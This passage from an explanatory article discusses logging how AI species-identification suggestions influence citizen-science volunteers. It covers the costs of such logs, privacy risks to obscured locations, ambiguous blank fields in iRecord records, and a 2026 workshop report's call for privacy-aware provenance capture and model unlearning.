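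Without the log, a researcher might apply the precision of unaided volunteers to everything labelled "human". If some volunteers had accepted the software's false rabbit identifications, the estimate would be too high, and the researcher could not tell why from the data.

Even the experts in this study had some help from software when labelling images. MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in pictures, detected animals in 1,357 images the experts had labelled empty. The experts looked again and changed 370 of those labels. These changes probably made the labels more accurate, but the experts describe no similar second look at pictures in which they had seen an animal and MegaDetector had detected none. Because Santoro and colleagues reported the numbers, readers can take this into account.

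### The costs of keeping a log

Software can automatically record most of a log, including the times, scores, model version and list of suggestions. Volunteers have to make the effort to record the features, their first identification and the reason for any change. In *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, an iNaturalist user proposes that observers lock in their own answer, which can be "unknown", before the software adds its own, which wouldn't count towards research grade. Another user objects that this would unfairly slow down people who already know the species and use the suggestions to save time.

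A project could reduce the burden by asking for a first answer on only one record in twenty, which would give 1,000 first answers from 20,000 records. If 100 of those answers were right but were followed by a wrong suggestion, and volunteers switched to the suggestion in 40 of those cases, the project could estimate the switching rate at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. It would not know which of the other 19,000 records were affected, and volunteers might behave differently when the app asks for their own answer first.

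Privacy is a harder problem, because a detailed log shows where a volunteer was and when, and lists the volunteer's mistakes. iNaturalist hides the locations of some threatened species and lets users do the same for any observation. Callaghan and colleagues explain that the site replaces the real coordinates with a random point in a grid cell that covers about 500 square kilometres at the equator. The public page shows only the month and year, though the exact date is available through GBIF.

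A public log could undo this protection. Original photographs often contain the exact coordinates where they were taken, and a list of "nearby" suggestions could help somebody narrow down the location. Projects could restrict the original file and the full log to trusted reviewers and publish only what other researchers need, such as whether the observer saw a suggestion. Camtrap DP already has a field that marks a picture as not public.

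An incomplete log can also make people too confident in a record, because a researcher may take a blank suggestion field to mean that the observer worked without AI. The field can be blank because the user turned off iRecord's classifier or didn't have a good enough phone signal to run it. But it is also blank in records from before March 2025, even if the app made a suggestion. The observer may also have used Merlin or ChatGPT, which iRecord's log wouldn't show. The log should therefore use different entries for "no suggestion shown", "not recorded" and "observer says they used another tool". Even a complete entry shows only that a suggestion was on the screen, not whether the observer read it.

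### What the 2026 workshop report asks for

Fortson, Shanley and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research*, report on a workshop that the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, held in Washington in April 2025. They want the US government to fund research on "lightweight, privacy-aware provenance capture". The records would cover what people did, how the AI models changed, and computing spread across devices such as volunteers' phones and a project's servers. Other people could then audit the results, reproduce them and credit contributors.

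The report treats this as an unsolved research problem. It doesn't specify which fields a log should contain or estimate its cost, and it notes that projects combining citizen science with computing still lack shared standards. It also recommends interfaces that prompt people to question AI suggestions, which a log alone would not do.

Fortson and colleagues also ask how an AI model could "unlearn" a volunteer's data if the volunteer asks a project to remove it. The project would first need to know which versions of the model were trained on that person's records. The log would therefore have to record which models were trained on each observation, as well as which model made each suggestion.
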